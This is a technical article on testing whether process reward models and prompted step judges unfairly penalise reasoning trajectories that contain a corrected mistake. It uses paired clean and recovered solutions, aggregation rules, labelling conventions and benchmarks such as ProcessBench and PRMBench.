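# Testing whether step judges unfairly penalize recovered errors, using pairs of trajectories with and without a corrected mistake

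## Step judges, recovered errors and the paired test

Language models solve many problems in steps, such as the lines of a calculation, the stages of a proof, or the actions of a model using software tools. The full sequence of steps is called a trajectory, and a step judge is any model that scores or labels the individual steps. Checking only the final answer takes less work, but it doesn't show where a long solution went wrong, and it accepts solutions that reach the right answer by faulty reasoning.

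A recovered error is a mistaken step that the same trajectory later corrects, so that the final result does not depend on it. Step judges may penalize a trajectory with a recovered error more than the mistake warrants.

In one example problem, a customer buys three notebooks at \$4 each and two pens at \$1.50 each, pays with \$20, and wants to know the change. The clean solution has four steps: the notebooks cost \$12; the pens cost \$3; the total is \$15; the change is \$5. The recovered version has five: the notebooks cost \$12; the pens cost \$2.50, which is wrong; the solver checks this and corrects it to \$3; the total is \$15; the change is \$5. In an unrecovered version, the solver does not correct the error and gets a total of \$14.50 and change of \$5.50.

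A recovered error differs from a detour, which is a reasonable approach that the solver tries and abandons without stating anything false. Converting the prices to cents and then back to dollars would be a detour.

### Uses of step scores

Step judges are most often used to choose among sampled answers. In best-of-N selection, a model writes N solutions to the same problem, the judge scores each one, and the highest-scoring solution becomes the answer. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), an influential OpenAI study, sampled 1,860 solutions per problem, and its judge picked a correct one for 78.2% of 500 held-out competition mathematics problems. In a variant called weighted majority voting, solutions with the same final answer pool their scores. If a judge marks down recovered errors, the recovered solution to the shopping problem can lose to one with the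 wrong change, or add too little weight to the vote for \$5.

Scores can also guide a search while the solution is still unfinished. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a beam search in which the generator proposes N first steps, the judge ranks them, and the search keeps the best N/M. The generator then proposes M continuations of each step it kept, and the cycle repeats until the solutions are complete. A low score can remove the branch containing "the pens cost \$2.50" before any check has appeared. That is defensible, because the step is wrong and nobody yet knows whether a correction will follow, but a low score after the correction is harder to defend. Both uses of scores remain standard. For example, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compares reward models by best-of-N selection, with N from 8 to 128, and by beam search.

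In training, the score becomes a reward. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a reward at the end of each reasoning step instead of one at the end of the response. Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 77.9% to 84.1%. With a reward for the whole answer only, it reached 81.8%. Some training schemes penalise recovered errors on purpose. In *Good Learners Think Their Thinking* (2025), a solution with the right answer still earns a negative reward for each incorrect thought in it, and the reward is strongest when all the sampled solutions to a problem are correct. If the judge also scored the sound steps after a correction too low, training would discourage those steps too, and the model would be rewarded less for correcting itself openly.

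The same uses arise for agents, which are models that act through tools over many steps. *ToolPRMBench* (2026) argues that a single reward at the end is often too sparse for such long tasks, and that search depends on accurate scores for intermediate decisions.

### Trained and prompted judges

A process reward model (PRM) is a model trained to output a score for each step of a solution. Usage varies: *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) applies the name to any function that divides a trajectory into steps and attaches a reward to each, learned or not. The narrower sense is more usual. Training needs solutions with a label y for every step, 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the common loss for one step as

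−[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)],

where r is the probability of correctness that the PRM predicts from the problem and the steps up to that point. Many PRMs output r directly. Others, which Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, class as generative, first write a critique of the step and then derive the score from it, often from the relative probability of the words "yes" and "no".

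The meaning of the score depends on where the labels came from. Human annotators usually record whether the step itself is right. Wang and colleagues instead had a language model finish the solution several times from each step, and counted the step as good if at least one completion reached the right answer. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, a report from Alibaba's Qwen team, object that such labels estimate whether the solution will succeed, not whether the step is correct. This matters for recovered errors. "The pens cost \$2.50" is false, but a capable model may well notice the mistake and still finish at \$5, and the completion method would then label the false step as good.

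A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model that receives the trajectory and written instructions for grading it. Its quality depends heavily on the model. In *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025), human checkers accepted 96.3% of the step labels from OpenAI's o1, 72.6% from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 66.8% from GPT-4o. These models are from 2024, and newer ones may well do better.

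The judge's instructions matter as much. Zeng and colleagues prompted a Llama model to find the earliest bad step in a solution, giving it definitions of good and bad steps and the correct answer. In their manual check, the model was right about 83% of the solutions it judged error-free. Without the definitions and the answer, agreement on that group fell to 7%. A result for a prompted judge is therefore specific to the model and prompt used.

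### How much of the trajectory the judge receives

Most PRMs work from left to right. In *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) write the score of step t as a function of the problem, that step and the steps before it, and point out that later steps cannot change the score. This holds even when the software processes the whole solution in one pass.

In the shopping problem, the recovered and unrecovered versions are identical up to "the pens cost \$2.50", so a left-to-right judge must give them the same scores up to there, apart from any randomness in the judge. Only the scores of later steps can reflect the correction.

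A judge that receives the whole transcript does not have this limit. Zhang, Gao and colleagues add a second pass that reads the steps in reverse, and they combine the two scores for each step. A prompted judge can be given the later steps in its prompt. One prompt in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) includes the steps before and after the one under review, and tells the judge to label that step incorrect if the later reasoning corrected a flaw in it. Seeing the later steps can raise or lower the judge's score for a mistaken step. The judge may excuse the mistake because the solver caught it, or notice it only because the solver pointed it out. It may also lower its score for the notebooks step, which came before the mistake.

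### From step scores to one score

Best-of-N selection needs one number per trajectory, which an aggregation rule computes from the step scores. The table applies four common rules to invented scores, where r₁ to rₖ are the scores of a trajectory with k steps. The clean version receives 0.95 on all four steps. In the column "mistake only", the judge gives the wrong pen price 0.10 and every other step 0.95. In the last column, the judge also lowers the total and the change to 0.70, although both are correct.

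| Aggregation | Formula | Clean | Recovered, mistake only | Recovered, later steps also lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | min(r₁, …, rₖ) | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Product | r₁ × r₂ × … × rₖ | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Mean | (r₁ + … + rₖ) / k | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Last score | rₖ | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.70 |

In the "mistake only" column, the judge correctly marked a false statement as false and did not mark down the other steps, yet the minimum and the product give the trajectory a very low score. A gap between trajectory scores can therefore come entirely from the aggregation. Aligned steps are those that appear with the same content in both versions, here the notebooks, the total and the change. A carry-over penalty is a drop in the judge's score on the aligned steps that follow the correction. In the last column, this penalty is 0.25 on each of the two steps and does not change the minimum.

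Lightman and colleagues used the product of the step scores because they defined a solution's score as the probability that every step is correct. By that definition, a recovered solution should score low, whatever its answer. They also tried the minimum and found little difference in selection accuracy (77.6%, against 78.2% for the product), but noted that the product is slightly biased against solutions with more steps. In the invented numbers, for example, five flawless steps at 0.95 multiply to 0.77, while four give 0.81. Wang and colleagues used the minimum, as did Zhang, Gao and colleagues, who cite the principle of the weakest link, since one fatal error is enough to make a solution fail. That principle fits less well when an error turns out not to be fatal. Yang and colleagues, who were concerned with solutions that correct themselves, used the last step's score.

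The mean dilutes a mistake instead of letting it decide the result. Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, work out what happens when m extra steps with average score b join k steps with average score a. If the original scores stay as they were, the mean changes by

m / (k + m) × (b − a).

For the recovered version, with one added step scored 0.10, this gives 1/5 × (0.10 − 0.95) = −0.17, which is the drop from 0.95 to 0.78 in the table. In a forty-step solution, the same error would lower the score by only about 0.02.

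### Reasons to suspect a penalty

Much of the training data for PRMs contains no examples of recovery. For PRM800K, the set of 800,000 human step labels behind their judge, Lightman and colleagues deliberately supervised each solution only up to its first incorrect step, to allow a clean comparison with training on final answers and to keep labelling costs similar. The practice continued after those reasons no longer applied. Zeng and colleagues discard every step after the first bad one, and so did the Qwen team in its initial experiments, on the grounds that the validity of a step "becomes irrelevant after an error occurs".

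Other work keeps the later steps and labels them wrong. *AutoPRM* (2024) does this for every step after the first significant error. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) does the same, but notes that a later step need not depend on all the earlier ones. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) treats a reward that drops at the first error and stays low afterwards as a strength of its method, which it is for the solutions in question, because their later steps are also wrong.

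These two kinds of data support different predictions. A PRM trained on labels of the second kind has been directly trained to score steps after an error low. One trained on truncated solutions has never seen a step after an error, so it has to extrapolate, and its scores there could be low, normal or erratic. Labels from completions, as in *Math-Shepherd*, may even make a PRM lenient, because wrong steps get good labels when the model completing the solution often recovers. The training data is therefore a reason to suspect a bias, but it doesn't establish how any particular judge behaves.

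The suspicion matters more now that models reason at length and often go back, correct themselves or try another approach. Yang and colleagues note that when models wrote short solutions without reflection, one mistake usually did spoil the rest, so the convention did little harm. In the long solutions they analysed, words such as "rethink" and "reconsider" appeared 2.5 times on average for grade-school problems and 12 times for problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Such words are only a rough sign of corrected mistakes, as a solver may reconsider a step that was right all along. Still, the same study found that existing PRMs judged correct solutions less accurately when these contained corrected mistakes. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) assumes that an error carries into all later steps, but states in an appendix that reflection and backtracking break this assumption.

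### The logic of the paired test

Comparing naturally occurring recovered and clean solutions is not enough, because recovered solutions also tend, for example, to come from harder problems and run longer. A paired test removes such differences by using two versions of the same trajectory, one with a mistake and its correction and one without. Both versions have the same task and correct result, and the remaining steps match word for word as far as possible. The tester runs the judge on both and compares the scores for the whole trajectory and for each aligned step. A consistent gap over many pairs is evidence that the corrected mistake, or something that came in with it, affected the judge's scores.

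Shihab and colleagues apply nearly the same reasoning to other changes. They altered 4,687 solutions by adding restatements, reordering steps where the logic allowed it, and inserting confident phrases such as "clearly". These changes were meant to leave the answer and its correctness untouched, so they argue that correctness cannot justify any change in the score. Yet adding restatements raised the score from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM by more than a tenth in 47.6% of cases. The recovered version of a solution is also longer than the clean one, so a paired test has to separate the effect of the mistake from the effect of the extra text.

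However, this argument applies only partly to recovered errors, because a recovered version contains a false step, while a restatement adds nothing false. A step judge has good reason to score the false step low, so the two versions need not get equal scores at every point, even when their final answers are the same.

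## Deciding when a lower score is unfair

A tester has to decide how much of the score gap between the clean and recovered versions the mistake justifies. In the recovered solution of the shopping problem, a judge can accurately give a low score to the mistaken step, "the pens cost \$2.50". It can also give low scores to the correction and the sound steps after it, which penalizes steps that don't contain the mistake. It can also score the whole trajectory lower than the clean version, which may or may not be fair depending on what the score is for.

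### The paired difference and the carry-over penalty

Let c₁, …, cₖ be the judge's scores for the steps of the clean version, r₁, …, rₙ its scores for the steps of the recovered version, and A the aggregation rule. The paired difference is

D = A(c₁, …, cₖ) − A(r₁, …, rₙ).

A positive D means that the recovered version scored lower. If m aligned steps follow the correction, and c′ⱼ and r′ⱼ are the scores of the j-th of them in the clean and the recovered version, the carry-over penalty is their average difference:

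C = [(c′₁ − r′₁) + … + (c′ₘ − r′ₘ)] / m.

C can be negative, which would mean that the judge scores sound steps higher when they follow a visible correction.

C excludes the correction because it has no exact counterpart in the clean version. The clean solver only states that the pens cost \$3, while the recovered solver also withdraws an earlier figure. Testers should therefore report the correction's score separately. As a check, they can do the same subtraction on the aligned steps before the mistake. For a left-to-right judge, the result must be zero, apart from randomness.

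Suppose two judges, A and B, both give every step of the clean version 0.95. For the five steps of the recovered version, judge A gives 0.95, 0.10, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.95, and judge B gives 0.95, 0.10, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.15. Both give the false pen price 0.10, but their scores differ from the correction onward.

| Aggregation | Clean, both judges | Recovered, judge A | Recovered, judge B | D, judge A | D, judge B |
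|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Mean | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| Last score | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.80 |

The carry-over penalty is 0 for judge A and 0.80 for judge B. The minimum gives both judges the same result because the false step has the lowest score in both columns, so later steps don't affect it. The product barely separates them, with paired differences of 0.74 and 0.81. A tester who records only these trajectory scores will miss the carry-over, as will one who uses a benchmark that checks only whether the judge finds the first wrong step.

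The mean separates the judges, but it mixes several effects. Judge B's paired difference is 0.64, of which 0.18 also appears with judge A. Of the remaining 0.46, 0.14 comes from the low score for the correction and 0.32 from the low scores for the total and the change. A tester therefore needs C as well as D. However, if a system selects solutions by their minimum score, judge B's carry-over does no extra harm to this solution. Replacing judge B with judge A would not help it, and only a different aggregation rule would.

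### What different labelling rules require

Judge B's scores look like a plain fault, yet under one common labelling rule they are right. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* attaches labels to prefixes, meaning the problem together with all the steps up to a given point, instead of to single steps. A prefix has the label y = 1 if it contains an error and y = 0 if it does not. It follows that

y(first t + 1 steps) ≥ y(first t steps),

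because adding a step cannot remove an error that is already there. The paper's reason for this choice is that steps after an error inherit it, which makes their individual correctness ill-defined. Once the solver has written "the pens cost \$2.50", every later prefix is wrong, including the complete solution with the right change. A drop that lasts beyond the correction follows from the definition, and by this standard it is judge A that gets the last three steps wrong.

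The definition suits only solutions in which the solver never goes back, so an appendix sketches an extension to solutions with corrections. It represents the reasoning as a graph of premises and conclusions, with arrows showing what follows from what. When the solver withdraws a conclusion, its node is removed. The judge then scores only the remaining derivation, written out as an ordinary solution, and a step gets credit if it lowers the estimated probability of error. In the shopping problem, the derivation that remains after the correction is the same as in the clean version, so by construction there would be no carry-over penalty. The proposal is conceptual and includes no experiment, and a person or a program would first have to work out what each correction withdraws.

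The conditional reward model in *Linking Process to Outcome* can produce a similar lasting drop for a different reason. For each step k, the model estimates h(k), the probability that the solution enters a "wrong state" at that step, given that it has not done so before. The running score is

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

No factor is greater than 1, so S can never rise. If h is 0.90 at the false pen price and 0.05 at every other step (invented values), S falls from 0.95 to 0.095 at the mistake and ends at about 0.08. The reward for a single step, log(1 − h(t)), depends only on the estimate at that step. It falls from −0.05 to −2.30 at the mistake and returns to −0.05 at the correction. A tester could therefore get a large carry-over penalty or none from the same model, depending on whether they record S or the step reward.

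"Wrong state" is also a narrower term than "error". It means a point from which the solution can no longer reach the correct answer, so a solution that reaches the correct answer never entered one. By that definition, even the false pen price does not deserve a low score if the solver later corrects it. But a left-to-right model has to estimate h before the correction appears. If half of all solutions with such a mistake recover, the best available estimate at the mistake is 0.5. S then stays at or below 0.5 even after the solver repairs the error, because later steps cannot raise it.

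This need not discourage self-correction in training, which uses the reward for single steps. During reinforcement learning with that reward, the model's accuracy on competition problems rose, and its solutions used expressions such as "let's check" more often, though these are only a rough sign of corrected mistakes.

Yang and colleagues wrote two labelling rules that allow steps after an error to count as correct. Under Error Propagation, a step is incorrect if it builds on an earlier error and neither corrects that error nor introduces a new approach. Under Error Cessation, a step after an error is correct if it fixes the error or introduces a new approach that is free of errors. Neither rule covers a step that doesn't build on the error, correct it or start a new approach. If the solver had priced the pens first and made the mistake there, the next step, "the notebooks cost \$12", would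 be such a case.

A rule for tool-using agents covers that case. Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, had people label 8,509 steps in 1,000 agent trajectories. Under their scheme, an error also makes the later steps that depend on it wrong, but only until the agent explicitly corrects it or moves on to a subtask that does not depend on it. Each step gets one of three labels:

- +1 for a correct step that advances the task, which expressly includes identifying an earlier error and taking suitable corrective action;
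- 0 for a reasonable step that achieves little, such as a request to a valid web address that happens to fail;
- −1 for an incorrect or harmful step, such as misreading a tool's output or repeating a failed action without changing the strategy.

Annotators can label most detours 0, whereas a two-way label forces them to call each one right or wrong. The word "explicitly" also matters for a paired test, because a solver who silently switched from \$2.50 to \$3 might not meet the condition, and annotators could then disagree about whether the error had ended.

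Applied to the recovered version of the shopping problem, the rules give these labels:

| Step | Once wrong, always wrong | Yang and colleagues | Fan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| The notebooks cost \$12 | Correct | Correct | +1 |
| The pens cost \$2.50 | Wrong | Wrong | −1 |
| Correction to \$3 | Wrong | Correct | +1 |
| The total is \$15 | Wrong | Correct | +1 |
| The change is \$5 | Wrong | Correct | +1 |

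The paired difference a perfect judge would show depends on the labeling rule. If a correct step counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the clean version has a mean of 1. Under "once wrong, always wrong", the recovered version has a mean of 0.20, so the expected difference is 0.80. Under the rules of Yang and colleagues or Fan and colleagues, the recovered version has a mean of 0.80, so the expected difference is only 0.20. Judge B's difference of 0.64 is nearer to 0.80, while judge A's difference of 0.18 almost matches 0.20.

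A carry-over penalty can therefore have two explanations. If the developers meant the score to show whether each step is sound, the judge is making mistakes, and better training data or a better prompt may help. If they trained the judge to report whether any error has occurred so far, it is working as intended, and the fault lies with anyone who uses the score for an unsuitable purpose, such as picking the solution most likely to have the right answer. For selection and for training, the rules that let an error end are usually better, because a corrected error no longer affects the result and discouraging sound steps has no benefit. "Once wrong, always wrong" remains reasonable for a user who needs work without any false statements, such as a model answer for students.

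### Grounds for a legitimate penalty

A tester who rejects "once wrong, always wrong" should still not treat every lower trajectory score as bias. In mathematics, a solver can usually withdraw a wrong line without consequence, but Fan and colleagues point out that an agent often can't undo an action, such as sending a mistaken email or deleting an essential file. Suppose an agent books a flight for the wrong day, notices, cancels it and books the right one. If the cancellation was free, the customer has the same ticket and bill as in the clean version. If it cost \$80, the final results differ, and the wrong booking does not count as a recovered error as defined here.

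The \$80 justifies a lower score for the trajectory, but not for the second booking, which was correct. The deduction most naturally belongs at the step that caused the damage. The labels of Fan and colleagues can mark that step as wrong but don't distinguish degrees of harm, since a misread search result and a deleted file both receive −1. A tester who wants to allow for damage therefore needs a separate measure of it. The question comes up often enough that testers need to settle it in advance. In successful trajectories, the annotators labelled 3.8% to 14.0% of steps as wrong, depending on the source of the tasks, although these figures don't show how many of the errors the agent corrected or how many did lasting harm.

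A designer may also prefer cleaner work among correct solutions, because it is easier to read and check. One way to build in this preference is to start from a step ratio,

q = (n₊ + 0.5 × n₀) / (n₊ + n₀ + n₋),

where n₊, n₀ and n₋ are the numbers of steps that the judge labels correct, neutral and incorrect. A solution whose final answer the judge accepts then scores 0.5 + 0.5q, and one whose answer it rejects scores 0.3q. The quality of the steps affects the ranking among solutions with accepted answers, but it can never lift a solution with a rejected answer above them.

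In the shopping problem, the clean version scores 1.00 under this rule. If the judge marks only the false pen price as wrong, the recovered version has q = 0.80 and scores 0.90. The unrecovered version, with one correct step out of four, scores about 0.08. The 0.10 gap between the clean and recovered versions reflects the preference the designer asked for, so a tester has no grounds for calling it unfair. If the judge also marks the correction, the total and the change as wrong, q falls to 0.20 and the score to 0.60. The additional loss of 0.30 comes from false labels on three correct steps, not from a preference for clean work. A tester can see these false labels in the step scores, even though the recovered version still ranks far above the unrecovered one.

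A penalty is hardest to assess when it reflects a forecast of whether the solver will succeed. During a search, or when there is no answer key, a visible mistake is evidence about the solver, and signs of struggle should lower the estimated chance of success. *The Shape of Overthinking* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) examined when such signs are informative, using 6,000 solutions that Qwen3-8B, a small open model, had written for 60 AIME problems, 100 per problem. The same model then labelled each line of the reasoning and scored how strongly it was a backtrack, meaning that the solver reconsidered, retracted or rederived a step.

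With a fairly low threshold for counting a backtrack, 93% to 96% of the correct solutions to the 2024 problems contained at least one, as did almost all of the wrong ones, so the presence of a backtrack barely helped to identify wrong solutions. The first backtrack typically came after about 2,000 words in correct solutions and 3,000 in wrong ones. The difference was much larger near the end, where backtracks made up 4% to 5% of the lines in the last twentieth of the reasoning in correct solutions and 21% to 25% in wrong ones. Wrong solutions also had more clusters, which the study defines as two or more backtracks that start no more than 500 words apart. They had about 4.7 clusters per solution, compared with 1.8 to 1.9 in correct ones.

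On this evidence, a judge has little reason to lower its score for an early, isolated repair, but good reason to do so for repeated reversals near the end. But a backtrack, like the words "rethink" and "reconsider", does not always mark a real mistake, and hard problems may lead to both more revision and more wrong answers. Length is also related to accuracy. When Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi dropped all outputs over 12,000 words, the accuracy of the remaining solutions to the 2024 problems rose from 73.2% to 80.6%. However, the difference in late backtracks remained after they aligned the solutions by relative progress, so length probably does not fully explain it.

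However, treating the score as a forecast justifies only a limited penalty, because a past mistake is relevant mainly to what the judge cannot check. In the shopping problem, the judge can verify with simple arithmetic that \$12 and \$3 make \$15 and that \$5 is the right change from \$20, so an earlier mistake with the pens should barely affect its estimate at the end. In a long proof with steps that are hard to verify, a similar mistake might reasonably lower the estimate more.

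The size of the penalty should also match actual outcomes. Suppose that, on the same problems, 90% of solutions without a visible mistake are right, and 85% of solutions with one early, corrected mistake are right (again, invented figures). A well-calibrated forecast would drop by about 0.05 after the correction, far less than judge B's 0.80. The second group must contain only solutions in which the correction has already appeared, because including uncorrected mistakes would lower its success rate and make the penalty look more justified than it is.

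### Fixing the standard before the test

A tester who chooses among these standards after seeing the scores can make almost any gap look fair or unfair. To avoid this, the tester should write down the following before running the judge:

1. State what the score is supposed to mean (for example, that this step is sound, that no error has occurred so far, or that the final answer will be right) and what the user will do with it. If the developers have documented the meaning, use their definition, and record separately whether it suits the intended use.
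2. Choose the labelling rule that fits this meaning, and label some pairs by hand. Decide in advance how to treat the correction, detours and steps that do not depend on the error.
3. Check that both versions of each pair end in the same state, without extra costs or lasting damage. Remove pairs that fail this check, or fix the deduction for the harmful step now.
4. Apply the aggregation rule to the hand labels to find the paired difference that the mistake justifies. Only the excess over this figure can count as unfair. With the minimum, the justified difference is already 1 under all three rules in the table of labels, so only the step scores can reveal an unfair penalty.
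5. Set the largest carry-over penalty that will still count as acceptable. For a judge of step soundness, it should be close to zero. For a forecast, it should be no larger than the drop in accuracy among comparable solutions.

For the shopping problem and a judge of step soundness, the entry might allow a low score for the false pen price but not for the correction. It might also allow a paired difference of up to 0.20 when using the mean, and a carry-over penalty of up to 0.05. The 0.05 limit is an illustration, and a real one should account for how much the judge's scores vary between repeated runs. Judge A meets all these conditions, while Judge B fails on the correction, the paired difference and the carry-over penalty.

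## What benchmarks built on the first error can and cannot show

Judge B misjudges steps only after the mistake, and several test sets for step judges don't label those steps. Their first-error labels record only the position of the earliest wrong step, or that there is none. Other benchmarks label every step, but most lack either corrected mistakes or matching solutions without the mistake to compare them with.

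### How ProcessBench works

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, from grade-school exercises to olympiad questions. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. A judge has to name the earliest step that contains an error, or conclude that every step is correct. The benchmark is still in use, for example in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*.

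Each solution's label is the number of its first wrong step, counting from 0, or −1 if there is no error. Three annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics labeled each solution, and up to two more joined if the first three disagreed. Zheng and colleagues discarded the solutions for which no three annotators agreed on a label, about 30% of the total.

Annotators looked for wrong calculations, invalid deductions, misunderstood concepts, and missing conditions or justifications. Beyond that, they relied on their own expertise. The published guidance has no rule for a step that the solver later corrects. On a plain reading, "the pens cost \$2.50" is a wrong calculation, so the recovered version of the shopping problem would get the label 1, which marks its second step. Some annotators may have excused such steps. If annotators often disagreed about them, the discarding rule would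 have removed recovered errors more often than other errors.

Zheng and colleagues stopped labeling at the first error because the correctness of later steps can be ambiguous. If a solver calculates x = 2 when x is 3, the algebra that follows may be valid but still use a wrong value. This is a good reason to stop when the error remains, but in the recovered shopping solution, the total of \$15 uses the corrected price, so its correctness is unambiguous.

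The metric combines two accuracies. Let a₁ be the share of solutions with an error in which the judge names exactly the right step, and a₂ the share of error-free solutions that it accepts. The score is their harmonic mean,

F1 = 2 × a₁ × a₂ / (a₁ + a₂),

which is low if either accuracy is low. On the grade-school problems, for instance, the *Math-Shepherd* model accepted 91.7% of the error-free solutions but found the first error in only 32.4% of the others, which gives an F1 of 47.9%.

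A solution with a correct final answer still counts as erroneous if any step is flawed. Such solutions are common on hard problems. Among solutions with correct final answers, the share with at least one flawed step was 3.5% for GSM8K and 18.8% for MATH, rising to 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH, which both contain olympiad-level problems. Across all four sets, 521 of the 1,700 solutions with correct final answers had a flawed step. Zheng and colleagues treat this as evidence against rewarding a model for its final answer alone.

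Most of the 521 are probably not recovered errors. A step can be flawed because it lacks a justification, two errors can cancel out, and some errors affect nothing that follows. The solutions are also short, averaging between five and nine steps, and none of the twelve models was trained to reason at length and check itself. A language model redivided the solutions into logically complete steps, so a slip and its immediate correction may have ended up in the same step. Nobody has published a count of the recovered errors in the set.

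### Why later steps cannot change the result

A process reward model outputs scores, so a tester must first turn them into a predicted error position. The usual method is to set a threshold τ, often 0.5, and take the first step that scores below it. For scores s₁, …, sₙ, the first flagged step is

f = the smallest t for which sₜ < τ,

or "none" if no score is below τ.

If a judge first flags step j, then s₁, …, sⱼ₋₁ are all at least τ and sⱼ is below it. A second judge whose scores for steps 1 to j fall on the same sides of the threshold also first flags step j, whatever the scores after step j are. If the two judges agree on the first flagged step in every solution, and on which solutions have no flag, they make identical predictions. They therefore score the same on both accuracies and on any other metric calculated from the first flagged step.

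Judge A has a carry-over penalty of 0 and judge B one of 0.80, but a benchmark built on the first error can give them the same score. Neither judge flags anything in the clean version of the shopping problem. In the recovered version, both name the second step as the first error because it gives a false pen price. If the annotators labelled that step as the first error too, each judge has an F1 of 100% on this pair.

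Adding more recovered errors to the test set would not help, because the proof holds for any collection of solutions. The metric also cannot show whether a left-to-right judge responds to a correction, because once the judge has flagged the false price, its prediction is the same whether or not a correction follows.

A carry-over penalty can influence the result only if the judge misses the original mistake. Suppose a third judge gives a score of 0.60 to the false pen price and 0.30 to the correction. The first step it flags is the correction, at step three, so its prediction is wrong. The metric treats this like any other misplaced error, so a tester who sees only the F1 cannot tell that the judge flagged a correction.

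For process reward models, a researcher can check the raw scores for steps after the first error, but has no human labels to compare them with. Prompted judges usually provide no such scores, because Zheng and colleagues asked them for the position of the earliest error as their final answer, not for a verdict on each step. The test data of PRM800K offer little help, since most of its solutions stop at the first error and Zheng and colleagues counted only 90 complete ones.

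### Whether the benchmark can favour harsh judges

The first-error metric does not directly reward a carry-over penalty, since judges A and B score the same on it. But it can penalize a judge that accepts a recovered solution as a whole. Such a judge might answer −1 because the solver later fixed the pen price. If the annotators marked the false price as the first error, this answer counts as a missed error.

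The possible effect on the score is modest. Suppose that 100 (an invented number) of the 521 flawed solutions with correct answers were recoveries, and that a judge answered −1 for these and made no other mistakes. ProcessBench has 2,221 solutions with an error, so the judge's accuracy on them would be 95.5%, and its F1 pooled over all four problem sets would be 97.7%. A judge that flagged every false step and everything after it would score 100%. A developer choosing between the two by F1 would pick the harsher one, even though the lenient judge might be better at selecting solutions with correct answers.

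The label is still right and the lenient judge wrong, because the task is to find the earliest error and \$2.50 is an error. But using F1 to decide which judge should select solutions or provide rewards is a problem, because these uses also depend on how the judge scores the steps after the error. If a developer chooses training data by F1 alone, the score does not penalize data that labels every later step as wrong.

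If the annotators had excused corrected mistakes instead, the recovered solution would have the label −1. The lenient judge would then be right. Judges A and B would both be wrong for flagging the false price, so their scores would still be equal.

### Benchmarks that label every step

A benchmark that labels every step can distinguish judge A from judge B, but the result depends on the labelling rule and on the mistakes in the test set. *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) provides 6,216 test cases with 83,456 step labels. GPT-4o created the cases by rewriting fully correct solutions from PRM800K to contain particular kinds of error. People checked a tenth of the cases and found the changes correct in more than 92% of them.

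Their metric, PRMScore, is a weighted sum of two F1 scores, one for recognising correct steps and one for recognising wrong steps. Unlike the F1 of ProcessBench, each is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the judge's verdicts of that kind that are right) and recall (the share of such steps that it finds). If the labels for the recovered shopping solution mark only the false pen price as wrong, judge A gets 1 on both F1 scores. Judge B gets 0.40 on both, because it accepts only one of the four correct steps and only one of its four flags is right. With weights that add up to 1, the PRMScores are also 1 and 0.40. Under "once wrong, always wrong", judge A gets 0.40 and judge B gets 1. Labels for every step therefore show the difference between the judges, but which judge scores higher depends only on the labelling rule.

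PRMBench cases average 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are wrong, and the first wrong step is usually around the eighth. About four or five steps per case therefore come after the first error but are still labeled "correct". A tester can check whether a judge marks these steps down, and can compare its scores with those for the original PRM800K solution. This would test whether an uncorrected error affects the judge's scores for later correct steps. None of the nine test categories covers corrected errors, so the benchmark has clean and flawed versions but no recovered ones.

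Another difficulty is that the benchmark counts redundant steps as faults. In 758 cases the wrong steps are redundant, and in another 758 the reasoning circles back to an earlier step, which together make up 24% of the benchmark. Song and colleagues acknowledge that redundant steps do not affect correctness, but penalize them because they waste computation and make a solution harder to follow. Under this rule, harmlessly converting the shopping prices to cents and back would be a fault. A mistake and its correction also fit the definition of redundancy, since a reader can delete both without harming the solution. A judge could therefore raise its PRMScore by becoming harsher on detours and recoveries, so testers should report results for the redundant and circular cases separately.

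One small category instead tests whether judges wrongly flag steps in correct solutions. It contains 165 solutions, written by the reasoning model QwQ, that take different routes to the answer, and a judge loses points for flagging any step. Most judges scored between 86.1 and 100, but this may partly reflect a general tendency to approve steps. ReasonEval-7B, for example, scored 99.5 on this category, but across the benchmark it accepted 95.5% of the correct steps and flagged only 21.2% of the wrong ones. A judge that approves nearly every step will show little carry-over, whether or not it understands corrections.

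A high PRMScore also doesn't show that a judge selects solutions well. Song and colleagues had seven process reward models choose among eight solutions per problem, and found almost no relation between a model's PRMScore and the accuracy of its choices (a rank correlation of −0.05). *Math-Shepherd* had the lowest PRMScore of the seven, at 47.0, but chose correctly 74.3% of the time, slightly more often than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which had the highest PRMScore. The selection accuracies differed by only a few points, so small changes could alter the ranking. Still, a carry-over penalty measured on steps need not cause an equally large loss in selection accuracy, so a tester who cares about selection has to measure that accuracy separately.

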